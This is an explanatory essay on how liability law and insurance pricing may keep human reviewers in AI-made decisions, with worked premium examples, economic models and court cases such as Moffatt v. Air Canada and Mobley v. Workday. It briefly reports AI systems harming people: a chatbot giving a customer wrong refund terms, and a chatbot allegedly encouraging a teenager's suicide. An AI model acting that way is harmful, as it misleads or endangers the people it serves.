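# Liability and insurance as brakes on autonomous AI

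## How liability and insurance put a price on removing a human decision-maker

Under liability law, courts decide who must pay when a decision harms someone. Insurance lets whoever might have to pay transfer part of that cost to an insurer for a fee. When an organisation uses artificial intelligence to make decisions its employees used to make, it has a financial reason to keep a person involved if the AI's mistakes cost more than the employees' did, or if insurers will not cover them. Lawyers, insurers and AI researchers disagree about how strong that reason is, and about whether that person meaningfully checks the AI's decisions.

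### One refund, decided three ways

Suppose a passenger asks an airline to refund a $600 fare after a death in her family. The airline's published rules entitle her to the money, but the airline refuses.

If an employee read the request and turned it down, the passenger can sue the airline for breaking its own terms. She might also sue the employee for carelessness, but she has little reason to. Employers are liable for their staff's mistakes at work, and the employee usually has less money, as Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* points out.

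If an AI system reads the request and drafts the refusal, and the employee approves it with a click, the airline and the employee remain possible defendants, and the company that built the system may become one too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed against the vendor, Workday. According to *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the theory was that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its tools.

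In the final case, the system refuses the passenger with no employee involved. Air Canada faced a similar case after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* describes the same tendency in cases around the world, with courts imposing liability on the people and organisations around the technology and never on the technology itself. According to the trade outlet PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) authorised the agent's conduct.

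So the passenger can sue the airline in every case. Removing the employee does not create a new liability, but it changes how the airline must defend itself, who else might share the blame, and how far a mistake spreads. An employee who misreads the bereavement rule might refuse a few dozen people before a colleague notices, while a system with the same error refuses everyone who asks.

### What a claimant has to prove

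Most claims of this kind rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court looks at the conduct of the person who made the decision or, if AI made it alone, the conduct of the managers who chose, tested and monitored the system.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective product. Under strict liability, a claimant must show that the product was dangerous and injured someone, but not that anyone was careless (AllLaw, *Strict Liability Rules and Defective Products*). Claimants typically plead strict liability together with negligence and breach of warranty (University of Iowa, *Products Liability*). It helps a pedestrian hit by a driverless car far more than an airline passenger who has only lost money, because US courts generally do not allow strict liability claims for purely financial losses.

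Under *respondeat superior*, or vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for its staff's negligence without being at fault itself. According to the UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?*, a claimant must show that an employee was negligent, that the negligence injured the claimant, and that the employee was doing the employer's work within the scope of the job. The doctrine doesn't apply without an employee, which is one reason lawyers now turn to agency law instead.

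Professional malpractice is negligence measured against what a competent doctor, lawyer or accountant would have done. Nolo's *What is respondeat superior in a personal injury case* notes that if an anaesthesiologist's malpractice harms a patient, the employer will almost certainly be liable too. A doctor who approves an AI's recommendation is still held to a doctor's standard. An AI has no licence or profession, so a patient harmed by an AI acting alone would probably have to claim instead that the hospital was negligent or the software was defective.

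When several parties are at fault, courts can divide responsibility by percentage, such as 30% to the airline and 70% to the developer, and reduce the award if the claimant was also careless. In some US states each defendant pays only its own share, while in others the claimant may collect the full award from any one defendant, which must then recover the other shares from the other defendants. An employee's approval matters because the developer can argue that the employee was at fault.

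It is unsettled which of these rules will govern AI agents. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior describes three camps, which favor product liability, ordinary negligence, and strict liability. She belongs to the third. An article in Lawfare argues that AI agents resemble traditional products more than people assume, and that courts can handle them with some adjustments to existing doctrines. The choice affects how much a human reviewer is worth to a company. Under negligence, a company that can prove reasonable care pays nothing, so a reviewer is useful as evidence of that care even if she catches few errors. Under strict liability, her value comes mostly from the errors she prevents.

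### Passing the bill on

The airline might try to recover its losses from the AI's developer, but standard contracts leave little room for that. OpenAI's business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers protect their customers. For most other harms, the deployer, here the airline, keeps the risk and turns to its insurers.

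Companies buy liability insurance in separate policies, each for a different kind of claim.

| Policy | What it ordinarily covers | A claim the refund system might produce |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, some reputational harm | A passenger follows the system's wrong medical advice and falls ill |
| Errors and omissions | Financial harm from mistakes in a service | Passengers sue over thousands of wrong refusals |
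| Directors and officers | Claims over how executives ran or described the company | Shareholders allege that executives exaggerated the system's accuracy |
| Cyber | Data breaches, intrusions and some fraud | An attacker tricks the system into revealing card details |

The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that which policy pays depends more on how the claimant frames the complaint than on the technology. The same faulty system can therefore lead to claims that fall under several policies, or under none. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes an insurance lawyer who could not say whether general liability or cyber insurance would cover an injury caused by an AI program.

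Each policy has a premium, which is its price, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. The customer usually bears the first part of any loss, called the deductible or retention. Exclusions remove whole kinds of loss from cover, and some insurers have begun to write them for AI. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which works well when losses are independent and badly when one cause sets off thousands of claims at once. A fault in one AI model could set off that many claims, because three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of corporate AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

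Their report, whose authors include insurers, brokers and AI researchers, offers a schematic formula for the premium:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The first three terms give the expected loss: the cost of an error, how often errors happen, and how much the customer uses the system. The next two adjust for the system's features and the industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for the chance of many claims at once.

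Suppose, hypothetically, that the airline's system handles 100,000 requests a year and makes one costly error per thousand, each costing 500 dollars. The expected annual loss is 50,000 dollars. With an accumulation factor of 1.25, a profit margin of 20 percent and no other adjustment, the premium is 78,125 dollars. If the insurer applies a factor of 1.2 to systems that act without human approval, the premium rises to 93,750 dollars. The extra 15,625 dollars for removing the human reviewer is less than the cost of employing one full-time in most rich countries. If each error cost 50,000 dollars instead, the extra premium would be over 1.5 million dollars.

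Trout and colleagues want underwriters, the staff who assess and price risks, to ask about a system's autonomy, including whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight there is, and how often the humans override it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring a system's level of agency, so that insurers could charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive fields unless those systems had safety mechanisms. These are proposals, but an adviser whom Andrews interviewed had started to see insurers look for human approval of AI-assisted messages to clients. The adviser could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard criterion.

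### The braking loop

Put together, these costs could act as a brake on automation:

1. The airline lets the system refuse refunds without an employee's approval, and saves the wages.
2. Wrong refusals that an employee would have stopped now reach passengers. Exclusions, low limits or retentions leave some of the losses without cover.
3. The airline's expected costs rise, through the losses it pays itself and through higher premiums.
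4. Once the added cost exceeds the saving, the airline restores the approval step, or decides against removing it elsewhere.

CSIS argues in a paper that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect forbidden. But it accepts that most current policies do cover AI, so the argument is more a forecast about coming renewals than a description of the present. CSIS also regards this brake on autonomous AI as accidental and wants governments to help insurers release it by making AI easier to insure.

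The loop can fail before any uninsured harm occurs. The AI may make fewer mistakes than the employee did, or the employee may have approved whatever the system proposed, so removing her changes nothing. If harm does increase, an old policy may pay for it. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An airline with such a policy may notice no new cost until its insurer rewrites the terms.

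Companies do not always pay for harm that their insurance doesn't cover, either. Many passengers will not sue over 600 dollars. At the other extreme, Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* points out that once damages would exhaust a company's insurance and bankrupt it, the company has no financial reason to avoid making the harm worse.

Premiums are also a weak incentive to keep human reviewers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw on two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so customers who invested in better security often saw no reward. An airline with careful reviewers might likewise pay the same premium as one that had dismissed them. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* is more hopeful about this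 history, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can check fairly easily whether a company has switched on a login control, but much less easily whether an employee reads the files she approves.

Even a company that bears the full cost of its AI's mistakes may respond without keeping a human decision-maker. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes activity levels, such as how many miles someone drives, from care levels, such as how cautiously they drive each mile. An airline could automate fewer refunds, or it could test the system better and automate all of them. Large companies can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, and continue automating. The cheapest response may be to add a human signature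 to the AI's decisions. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may settle for "symbolic safeguards" that reduce a customer's exposure to lawsuits without making its AI any safer.

### Why it matters who stays

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because these institutions needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom can refuse an order. People also influence these institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the influence that comes from being needed may matter more. If AI takes over the work, that influence fades, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper argues that competition drives this process, because companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to rivals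 that hand control to AI.

Liability pushes the other way, because a competitor that hands over control also takes on the cost of the errors, even if no legislature passes a new oversight rule. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the decline in human influence. Liability that worked as a brake would interrupt the use of AI, if not its development. But Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that mandate human oversight to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The same reasoning applies to liability, because as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, removing a person saves more money and the expected cost of errors per decision falls.

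The argument also depends on what the remaining people can do. If the airline's employee has six minutes per case, the passenger's file, the fare rules and the authority to reverse a refusal, she can catch and change a wrong decision, so her review is substantive. Her review is nominal if she has nine seconds per case and a manager who questions every reversal. She then signs whatever the system decided and remains formally responsible for it. An official who could refuse had some power over the institution that needed her, but an employee who can only sign has almost none.

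Giving a person formal authority over a decision does not ensure that she acts as a check on the AI. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which automated advice weakened people's judgment even though they still made the final decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) concludes that a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can stop an automated decision, is no longer a safeguard once she treats the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge. She may still be useful to her employer as a liability shield, who helps move legal blame away from the firm, or as what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. Trout and colleagues recommend collecting data on how often reviewers override the AI, but a low rate can result from either an excellent system or an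 inattentive reviewer. Slipping known errors into the review queue would show whether the reviewer is paying attention.

Companies may not intend to keep either kind of reviewer for long. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, and many expected to loosen it. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Even if liability and insurance slow that release, they may not ensure that the remaining reviewers have enough time to judge what they approve. An employee with either six minutes or nine seconds to review can satisfy an insurer's demand for human approval or a court's interest in who signed.

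## When theory says the price of risk keeps a person in the decision

A company thinking of letting an AI system act without approval can compare what it would gain with what it would have to pay. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a simple deployment condition: automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains. In symbols:

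$$W > P + K + R$$

*W* is the benefit and *P* is the premium. *K* is what the company spends on controls, including human review. *R* is the expected cost of losses the insurer won't pay because they fall below the deductible, above the limit or under an exclusion.

A reviewer adds to *K* and, if she catches errors, reduces *P* and *R*. The system may pass the test with or without her, so the company will choose whichever option leaves it better off. It will keep her if she lowers the premium and the remaining risk by more than she costs. That depends on whether the company expects to pay for the harm it causes and whether its insurer can tell that she prevents some of it.

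### Care, activity and defendants who cannot pay

Much of the underlying theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In his models, someone who might injure others chooses how much care to take. More care costs more but makes an accident less likely. If *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

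$$x + p(x)h$$

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm by three percentage points. That precaution is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of expected harm.

For an AI system, care includes how thoroughly someone reviews its output, and the activity level is the number of decisions the company automates. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell showed that strict liability gives a company reason to choose both well. Under negligence, a careful company isn't liable, so it has reason to take care with each decision but not to automate fewer of them. If a well-reviewed system still wrongly refuses some people, they bear the loss and the company keeps the savings.

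These incentives weaken when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety. In the model, the poorest injurers take no care under strict liability, and care rises with assets. A negligence rule gives injurers with few assets more reason to take care, because due care frees them from liability, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. A thinly funded start-up might therefore keep a human reviewer if courts treat having one as proof of due care, and dismiss the reviewer if the company would be liable anyway.

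Insurance can help, but poor companies have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. Governments can make cover compulsory, and Shavell examined the effects in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). He takes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, her expected liability is $1,000. If the law leads her to buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a premium of $5,000, which reflects more of the harm she might cause. She also has more reason to be careful, provided the insurer can observe her care. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save her $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability if she were uninsured.

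If the insurer cannot observe care, the same policy makes her less careful, because her premium no longer depends on what she does and the insurer pays for much of any accident. Paying a $10,000 premium also leaves her with only $90,000 to lose. Shavell concludes that requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets may then be better than requiring insurance.

His 1986 paper gives the example of insurers that can cheaply verify that a plant has a safety device but may not be able to tell how well a utility trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer might be able to verify that an AI system has an approval button, but have more trouble telling how much attention the person who presses it is paying.

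### A worked example

Suppose a lender's AI system decides 100,000 applications a year, and 0.2 percent of its decisions harm someone, at a cost of $2,500 each. (The figures are invented.) The lender is liable for all the harm and insures against it in full. Expected claims are 200 times $2,500, or $500,000. The insurer adds a premium loading of 40 percent to cover uncertainty, capital and its own costs, so the premium is $700,000.

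The lender could pay for substantive review instead. At $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4 per decision, or $400,000 a year. If the reviewers catch 60 percent of the harmful decisions, expected claims fall to $200,000 and the premium to $280,000. The total is $680,000, $20,000 less than with no review.

Nominal review would take 36 seconds per decision and cost 40 cents, or $40,000 a year. Suppose these reviewers catch nothing, but the insurer cannot tell them from careful reviewers and charges the same $280,000 premium. The lender then pays only $320,000 in total.

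| Arrangement | Review | Premium | Total | Total if errors fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $70,000 |
| Substantive review | $400,000 | $280,000 | $680,000 | $428,000 |
| Nominal review | $40,000 | $280,000 | $320,000 | $68,000 |

If the system improves until it makes a tenth as many errors, substantive review still costs $400,000 but saves only $42,000 in premium, so it is dropped first. Nominal review saves the same $42,000 and costs $40,000, so keeping it still saves a net $2,000.

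Substantive review would actually disappear long before errors fell tenfold. Review pays for itself if it costs less per decision than

$$\text{share of errors caught} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{harm} \times (1 + \text{loading})$$

Here the threshold is 0.6 × 0.002 × $2,500 × 1.4, or $4.20. At $4 a decision, substantive review stops saving the lender money if the error rate falls from 0.2 percent to about 0.19 percent, or if reviewers' pay rises by more than 5 percent. If half the victims never claimed, the threshold would be $2.10, and the lender would not have hired careful reviewers at all. Nominal review still saves money until the error rate falls to 0.019 percent, as long as the insurer remains fooled.

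The insurer has good reason to check whether the lender's review is substantive. If the review is nominal, the insurer collects $280,000 and expects to pay $500,000 in claims, a loss of $220,000. If the review is substantive, it expects to make $80,000 before its own costs. An audit would need only twenty planted errors, because careful reviewers would catch about twelve and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of catching fewer than five. Once the insurer charged the correct premium, nominal review would cost the lender $740,000, the most of the three options, and substantive review would be the cheapest.

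But the insurer has less reason to audit as the AI improves. After the tenfold fall in errors, the insurer loses $22,000 on the lender with nominal review. A $50,000 audit, clearly worthwhile before, now costs more than the loss it would prevent.

An insurer that doesn't audit could raise its price for everyone who reports having reviewers. Suppose only half of these customers review carefully. Average claims are $350,000, so the premium is $490,000. A careful lender now pays $890,000 in total and would save money by dismissing its reviewers. As careful lenders leave, the average claim rises, until the premium reaches $700,000 and even nominal review wastes $40,000. Lenders then drop nominal review too, unless a reviewer's signature is worth $40,000 as a liability shield. Xu and colleagues simulated a similar spiral among users of AI agents. When the insurer charged one price for a product,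 low-risk customers left and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest.

The example also depends on the loading. Without it, the lender would pay $500,000 with no review and $600,000 with substantive review. The reviewers cost $400,000 and prevent $300,000 of harm, so they fail Shavell's test of a worthwhile precaution. The lender keeps them only because the loading makes each dollar of expected claims cost it $1.40.

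The case for keeping the reviewers also depends on strict liability, under which the lender pays for every harmful decision. In Shavell's model of negligence, due care is the level that minimises the combined cost of care and accidents. A court applying that standard would not require these reviewers, and a lender that was careful in other ways would owe nothing for the 200 errors. Its premium would be small, and it would have little reason to keep a person in the loop. A lender may therefore keep a reviewer under strict liability but drop her under negligence, the opposite of what happened at the start-up with too little money to pay. A negligence rule would protect her job at a solvent lender only if courts expected more checking than the cost calculation justifies.

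### Choosing which decisions to review

The lender has so far reviewed every decision or none, but errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose it could identify a fifth of its applications that contain 70 percent of the harmful decisions. Reviewing only those would cost $80,000 and catch 42 percent of all errors, lowering the premium to $406,000. The total of $486,000 is far below the cost of reviewing everything or nothing, so the lender would keep people in the decision for only that fifth of applications.

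Xu and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. Their rule is to intervene before an action when

$$\text{expected claims without review} - \text{expected claims with review} \geq \text{cost of review}$$

They estimate expected claims from the agent's trace, which records its steps, and the amount the customer could lose. In one example, an agent repairs date-handling code and then updates a company's live database. It spends most of the session reading files, which cannot damage anything. When it reaches the database update, the estimated chance of failure rises from about 6 to 23 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is roughly $6,500. The researchers assume that an engineer's review costs $80, so it is worthwhile if it prevents just over 1 percent of that loss. The lender's average decision carries an expected loss of only $5, so even a $4 review would have to prevent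 80 percent of the loss to be worthwhile, leaving the loading aside.

To test pricing, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes of agents working for different kinds of customers. When the insurer knew only which product a customer used, its estimate of the expected loss was off by an average of $17,700 per episode. Using the traces and customer details cut the error to $569. A single price also made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000.

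This result is encouraging for an insurer, but the simulation makes the task easy. It generates each trace from a hidden probability of failure, which the insurer then has to recover from the trace. Real records contain less information. On 5,000 real coding sessions, the same kind of risk score ranked a failed session as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A failed coding task also does not necessarily cause a loss that someone can claim for.

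More accurate premiums change who pays for accidents but do not prevent them, so in a separate test on records of 1,000 real coding sessions, better pricing left the worst losses unchanged. The review rule cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, to about $3,100, while intervening in 18.8 percent of sessions. A cruder rule, triggered whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, intervened in 25.7 percent of sessions and left losses of about $5,000.

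The sessions were real, but nobody reviewed or stopped the agents while they worked. The researchers assigned a dollar loss to each session and assumed how much of it an intervention would prevent. If reviewers approved everything, the reduction would disappear. Experts audited 300 of the traces and accepted 295 of the labels unchanged, which suggests that the labelling rules are sensible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses. They had no settled insurance claims to work from, and they present the results as a comparison of policies, not as a guide to actual premiums.

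They also argue that insurers can price an agent this way only if it has a defined role, with limited permissions and a history of comparable tasks. The more kinds of action an agent can take, the more past sessions an insurer needs to estimate the risk. A company can therefore also meet the deployment condition by restricting what the agent can do, instead of hiring a reviewer.

A company can also set money aside. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that prices each of an agent's actions and lets the action proceed if the price fits within a reserve of capital. If the reserve is too small, a person must sign off on large payments, and commitments to outsiders go to a designated person. A company that sets aside more capital therefore needs fewer human approvals. The required reserve varied 22-fold across the four settings Chen tested, which included database changes and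 customer refunds.

### When every customer claims at once

The example so far assumes that errors are independent. The lender expects 200 harmful decisions a year, but chance will move its annual claims by about $35,000 either way. If an insurer covers 10,000 such lenders, their good and bad years largely cancel out, and the average claim per lender varies by only about $350.

This no longer works if the lenders use the same AI model and an update breaks it. Xu and colleagues represent the problem with a single coin toss shared by all customers. With probability *q*, it is a bad year for everyone. Let the average claim be μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a bad one. As the number of customers *N* grows, their individual luck cancels out, but the shared coin toss remains, and the variance of the average claim approaches

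$$q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

*N* does not appear in the formula, so selling more policies doesn't help.

Suppose a bad year comes once a century and multiplies errors by ten. Claims average $500,000 per lender in ordinary years and $5 million in the bad one. Across all years, the standard deviation of average claims per lender is about $448,000, whether the insurer covers a thousand lenders or a million. In the bad year, a premium of $700,000 leaves the insurer an average of $4.3 million short per policy. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets per customer are below average bad-year claims by any fixed amount, its chance of ruin does not fall below *q*, the probability of a bad year, however many customers it has.

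Insurers can respond by holding more capital and charging for it. In another of Xu and colleagues' simulations, the share of runs in which premiums covered claims and administrative costs rose from 4.5 to 79.8 percent when insurers added a heavy charge for extreme losses, but fewer customers bought the cover at that price.

The higher charge makes a careful reviewer more valuable. If the lender's reviewers still caught 60 percent of errors in the bad year, claims would be $2 million instead of $5 million, and the insurer would need far less capital behind the policy. This assumes that people notice a shared fault as readily as ordinary mistakes. They may not, if they have come to trust the model after years of good performance, or if the new errors look reasonable.

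Correlated losses could also keep reviewers in place longer as AI improves. In the worked example, a tenfold fall in errors cut the premium from $700,000 to $70,000. Suppose instead that ordinary errors fell tenfold but the rare bad year stayed just as bad. Average annual claims, counting both kinds of year, would fall from $545,000 to $99,500, and the insurer would need slightly more capital than before to survive the bad year. The premium would therefore fall by much less than tenfold.

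Alternatively, the insurer can cap or exclude losses from a shared failure, leaving the lender to bear them. A rich lender would then have a strong reason to keep reviewers who could limit the damage. A lender with only $1 million in assets would not, since it loses the same $1 million whether the bad year costs $2 million or $5 million. The exclusion may therefore do nothing to keep reviewers at the companies least able to compensate their victims.

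### The cost of checking

The lender's reviewers cost $4 a decision throughout these examples. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the cost of checking will become the main limit on how much AI people can use safely. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human experts. They model the cost of verification as

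$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S}$$

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes to learn whether the result was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer may discover a coding error in seconds. A lender may wait years to learn that it should have refused a loan, and someone remains responsible for the decision all that time. Experienced people can judge sooner, but checking still becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

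Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Companies will automate these tasks anyway, because each company keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. Liability and insurance can shrink this zone by making companies willing to spend more on verification. The paper proves this formally, though the result is unsurprising, since companies willing to pay more for checking can afford to check at least as many tasks. The model doesn't estimate how many tasks they could afford to check.

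A footnote is more informative about how long people will stay in the decision. It models a company that sets its verification budget to minimise the combined cost of checking and of paying for unverified failures. The best budget rises with the share of harm the company must pay for and with the number of agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. The lender responded in the same way when its error rate fell. If agents improve while the law stays the same, a company that responds sensibly to liability will spend less on checking each one, though it may run many more of them.

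Reviewers may hasten their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next version of the system. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In their worked example, reviewers needed to help reduce the error rate by only about 5 percent to put themselves out of work. Automating junior jobs also removes the practice through which people become experts, which could make good reviewers scarcer and more expensive just as companies have less reason to hire them.

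Organisations may also keep people in a decision for reasons unrelated to liability. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Susan Athey and co-authors, in which workers put less effort into finding useful information when an AI usually makes the decision. An organisation that needs this information may leave the decision with a person even if the AI predicts outcomes better.

For many companies, though, the obvious replacement for a human reviewer is a second AI. If an AI checker could review the lender's decisions for 4 cents each and catch the same 60 percent of errors, the total cost would be $284,000, less than any arrangement in the table. Unlike nominal review, the checker would prevent harm in ordinary years. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, particularly if both have the same architecture and learned from similar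 data. In the bad year, it might approve the errors the lender most needs it to catch. An insurer that judged the checker by its performance in ordinary years would charge too little, much as it did for nominal review.

Catalini and colleagues expect some software companies to start selling guaranteed results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". The vendor would run the agents, employ experts to check the agents' work and pay when something went wrong. This would ease the problem of unobservable care, because the vendor would supervise the experts and also pay for the errors they missed. The vendor could still dismiss the experts once they cost more than they saved. The guarantee would be worth little unless the vendor had enough capital to honour it in a year when one fault affected all its customers.

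## Court rulings and statutes on who pays for AI errors

Few vendors yet guarantee their AI's results, so courts and legislatures decide who bears the loss when a system harms someone. Their decisions give a company a reason to keep a human reviewer only if it has to pay more for errors in unreviewed output than for errors in output that a person reviewed. A rule can also raise the cost of using AI whether or not anyone reviews the output, or make the reviewer pay for the error.

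### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could travel first and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days. A page linked from the chatbot's answer stated that Air Canada did not allow this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and spent months asking for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

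In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It held that customers did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

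Air Canada would presumably have owed the same amount if an employee had given the same wrong advice by phone. The decision therefore makes misinforming customers more expensive, but not specifically when software does it. It does remove a possible incentive to automate. If the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", Air Canada could have escaped liability for its advice by replacing employees with software.

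The ruling carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley, writing to a mailing list, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal inferred carelessness without knowing how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied no evidence about this. A company with good testing records might do better. But if courts reason the same way, evidence of careful review will do little to help a company whose chatbot misinforms a customer.

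### Workday and the employers' recruiters

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and got none. Chang notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that the rejections often came within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened Mobley's file. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but not the employers.

US discrimination law applies to an employer's "agent" as well as to the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, the claim that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantaged a protected group. She accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and that its software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others rather than just applying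 employers' criteria "in a rote way".

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed in June 2026. In July Lin refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

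More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court in two filings on 10 November to break up that group and to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has awarded damages or found that the software discriminated against anyone.

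In its defence, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that the recruiters and hiring managers who use its software chose whom to reject. If the court accepts this without asking how those people worked, Workday could avoid liability by pointing to a recruiter it doesn't employ, even if she followed every recommendation.

If Mobley's theory prevails, vendors will take a greater risk by selling software that rejects applicants than by selling software that only stores their files. Chang makes a similar distinction between vendors whose software scores candidates and those that supply a database. Of the cases discussed here, Mobley's comes closest to raising the cost of letting software act without a person, though mainly for the vendor. Employers were already liable for discriminatory hiring, and Fellows expects applicants to keep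 suing them.

The agent theory is harder to apply to Workday because an agent normally works under someone's control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers keep the right to control the software, since they can disable features, audit results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. That right is enough even if they rarely use it. An override button might therefore help an applicant sue the vendor even if no recruiter ever presses it.

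The recruiter herself is less likely to be held liable, because in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993) the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Lin declined to make individual supervisors personally liable under these laws. Workday tried to rely on that decision, but Lin found that the court's concern for employees with limited means did not extend to a software company.

Workday could still defeat the age claim for a reason unrelated to AI. It argues that the federal age law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way.

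### Chatbots as products

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to kill himself. Her claims included strict liability, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). According to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*, families argued that Google, which had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, had substantially participated in developing the technology.

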